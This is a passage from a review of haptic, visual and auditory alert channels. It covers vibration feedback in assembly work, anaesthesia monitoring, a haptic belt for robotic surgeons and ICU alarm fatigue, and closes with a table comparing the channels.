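Kosch describes an experiment in which touch did worse than sight. Sixteen workers with cognitive impairments, all employed in manual assembly, built models from 24 Lego Duplo bricks. The errors were the workers' own rather than an AI's, and the workers had no second task. A camera system detected when they reached into the wrong bin, and a researcher watched for misplaced bricks and triggered the feedback by hand.

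The feedback was a red light over the whole work area, a deep tone from a directional speaker, or a vibration in a work glove. Four workers stopped because they disliked the glove or its vibration, so the averages cover the other twelve.

| | Red light | Tone | Vibrating glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 434 s | 445 s | 575 s |
| Bricks taken from the wrong bin | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Bricks placed wrongly | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
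| Workers who liked it best | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The number of errors did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. That isn't surprising, because the feedback came after each error and could only help prevent later ones. Workers finished significantly faster with the red light than with the glove, and Kosch concludes that they perceived the light faster and so recovered from errors sooner.

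The experiment did not measure how quickly they perceived either signal, however. The glove added 141 seconds, and workers made an average of 6.5 errors while using it:

141 / 6.5 ≈ 22 seconds per error

Some workers did not feel the vibration or pay attention to it, and discovering an error several bricks later could easily add 22 seconds, which is far longer than it takes to feel a vibration. But the glove may also have made the bricks harder to handle, which would explain the result if it added about six seconds per brick. A comparison group wearing the glove with its motors off would have distinguished between these explanations.

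The vibration was also the shortest signal, at 1.2 seconds compared with 2.5 for the light. But the averages leave out the four people who tolerated the glove worst, so they probably make the glove look better than it was.

An earlier experiment with students suggested that combining vibration and light might be the best way to report assembly errors. Vibration keeps errors private, but many of the workers said they did not mind others seeing their mistakes, and one worried that his supervisor would no longer notice them. A silent alert can also be a disadvantage when a colleague could have helped.

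### Brief alerts and continuous displays

The glove vibrated only after an error. A touch display can also run continuously, so the wearer can follow a changing quantity without looking at a screen. Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues (2021) describe both kinds in *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology*, a review of devices for hospital staff. An alarm display vibrates when a reading becomes abnormal, while a continuous display conveys whether the reading is rising, falling or steady.

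Anaesthetists have to watch the patient's skin colour and breathing as well as a monitor that may be out of their direct line of sight. Earlier research had found that alarm-like vibrations and continuous sounds could both help people monitor patients while doing other tasks. In *Continuously Informing Vibrotactile Displays in Support of Attention Management and Multitasking* (2011), Ferris and Sarter combined these ideas by using continuous vibrations to convey patient data during simulated anaesthesia. The data came from a simulated patient, not an AI system.

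A continuous display can give earlier notice than an alarm. An alarm set to go off when blood pressure has fallen by 20% gives no signal at 5%, 10% or 15%, but a continuous vibration could convey the trend from the start. The anaesthetist could then choose a convenient moment to look at the monitor.

But she has to notice that the vibration has changed, and tactile change blindness makes this hard. In *When visual transients impair tactile change detection*, people spotted nearly every change when one vibration pattern immediately followed another, but missed many when there was a short gap between the patterns. They missed even more if something flashed on a screen as the second pattern began. A signal detection analysis indicated that the flash made the change harder to perceive, rather than just making people more reluctant to report it.

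A vibration still competes with the screen for attention to some extent. People also detect fewer changes in vibration when walking than when sitting, and pressing a button or turning a steering wheel can hide a change. More complex patterns are harder to follow.

One compromise is a brief vibration that signals the direction and size of a change. Andrade and colleagues describe a forearm device by Ng and colleagues that had six patterns, for rises and falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. The wearer would learn of a drop in blood pressure at 10% and again at 20%, without having to compare the current vibration with an earlier one.

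### Comfort, fit and training

Ten engineering students tested that forearm device. They detected its signals significantly better than sounds alone, and six said the sounds were poor at attracting attention. But nine reported discomfort, including numb arms from tight straps, itching, and wires that restricted their movement.

A loose vibrating device is more comfortable, but its alerts are harder to notice because it transmits vibration badly. Klunder (2026) faced this trade-off in *Design and Validation of a Haptic Belt*, a Delft master's thesis on alerts for surgeons who operate through a robot. The surgeon sits at a console looking at a magnified image, cut off from much of what happens in the room. Klunder considered a loosely fitting vest, which scored well on comfort, but rejected it partly because the vibrations would be less clear. The final design was a stretchy belt with 12 small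 motors across the lower back, leaving the arms free.

In one study, five vibration patterns stood for recurring problems in the operating room. Ten people recognised 99.3% of them when they had nothing else to do and 96.0% while using a robotic surgery trainer, so the surgical task interfered slightly with reading the vibrations. The alerts did not significantly worsen their performance on the trainer.

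Five whole patterns seem easier to read than a code with several parts. In the water-tank experiment, each finger vibration had three parts, which made 18 possible combinations, and people read all three parts correctly only about 70% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks and devices differed, but it supports giving each vibration a single meaning.

Klunder also required the belt to weigh less than a kilogram, take no more than 30 seconds to put on or remove, and work for a full eight-hour shift. Lights on the outside show staff which motors are running. Such lights would also have reassured the worker whose supervisor couldn't tell when his glove vibrated. The prototype still needed a power cable.

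Hospitals would also have to limit the number of alerts. Andrade and colleagues report that intensive-care nurses may be exposed to as many as 700 alarms per patient per day, or about one every two minutes. Sending these alarms to the responsible nurse's wrist would make the ward quieter for everyone else, but the nurse would still receive all of them. *SAVIOR ICU* (2019) proposes alarms that combine sound and touch so that staff can identify them more easily. This could spare nurses some unnecessary trips to the monitor, but it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

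The review by Andrade and colleagues included ten studies of touch displays, but few tested them with critical-care professionals. A short session with volunteers can show that people can recognise a vibration, but not whether a clinician will still act on it in the seventh hour of a shift or after a month of mostly unimportant alerts.

The same review also covers ten studies of head-mounted displays, which let clinicians see a patient's readings without turning to a monitor. These displays can show words and numbers, which a belt cannot, but they still compete for visual attention with whatever else the wearer is looking at.

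### The channels side by side

The table includes results from all the experiments. "AI" marks cues tested on real or simulated AI output, and "Other" marks those tested on other signals, including alarms and simulated cockpit automation. The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the channels. None of the vibration results come from people checking AI-written text or code.

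| Channel | Noticing | Speed | Amount of meaning | Interference | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on a screen | Other: 83% for small labels, 99% for flashing circles | Other: slower than wrist vibrations for pilots; faster work than with a vibrating glove | AI: words, figures and links to evidence | Other: often high when the main task is visual | AI: people overlook errors that have no mark |
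| Tone | Other: 98% with no second task, 54–71% while guiding aircraft | Other: about as fast as a vibrating seat for drivers | AI: a beep can flag a sentence but not the doubtful word | Other: often lower than for a visual cue | Other: noise, alarm fatigue and inattentional deafness |
| Speech | AI: listeners found 38–49% of dictation errors in short messages | AI: about 4.5 seconds to hear and judge a sentence | AI: full sentences, but not spelling or layout | AI: some blind users worried that it would mask their surroundings | AI: wrong words can sound like the right ones |
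| Brief vibration | Other: nearly 100% for pilots, lower with a weak belt | Other: one to three seconds faster than cockpit labels | Other: five patterns, read correctly 96% of the time during another task | Other: little measured effect on flying or simulated surgery | Other: poor fit, arm movement, discomfort and masking |
| Continuous vibration | Other: people miss many changes between patterns | Other: depends on when the wearer notices a change | Other: the level or trend of a reading | Other: screen flashes make changes harder to feel | Other: movement and complex patterns hide changes |
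| Vibration added to a visual cue | Other: nearly 100% for pilots | Other: faster than sight alone (g = 0.63 for touch feedback) | Other: the screen supplies the detail | Other: no measured harm to pilots' flying | Other: adds little if the visual cue is already clear |
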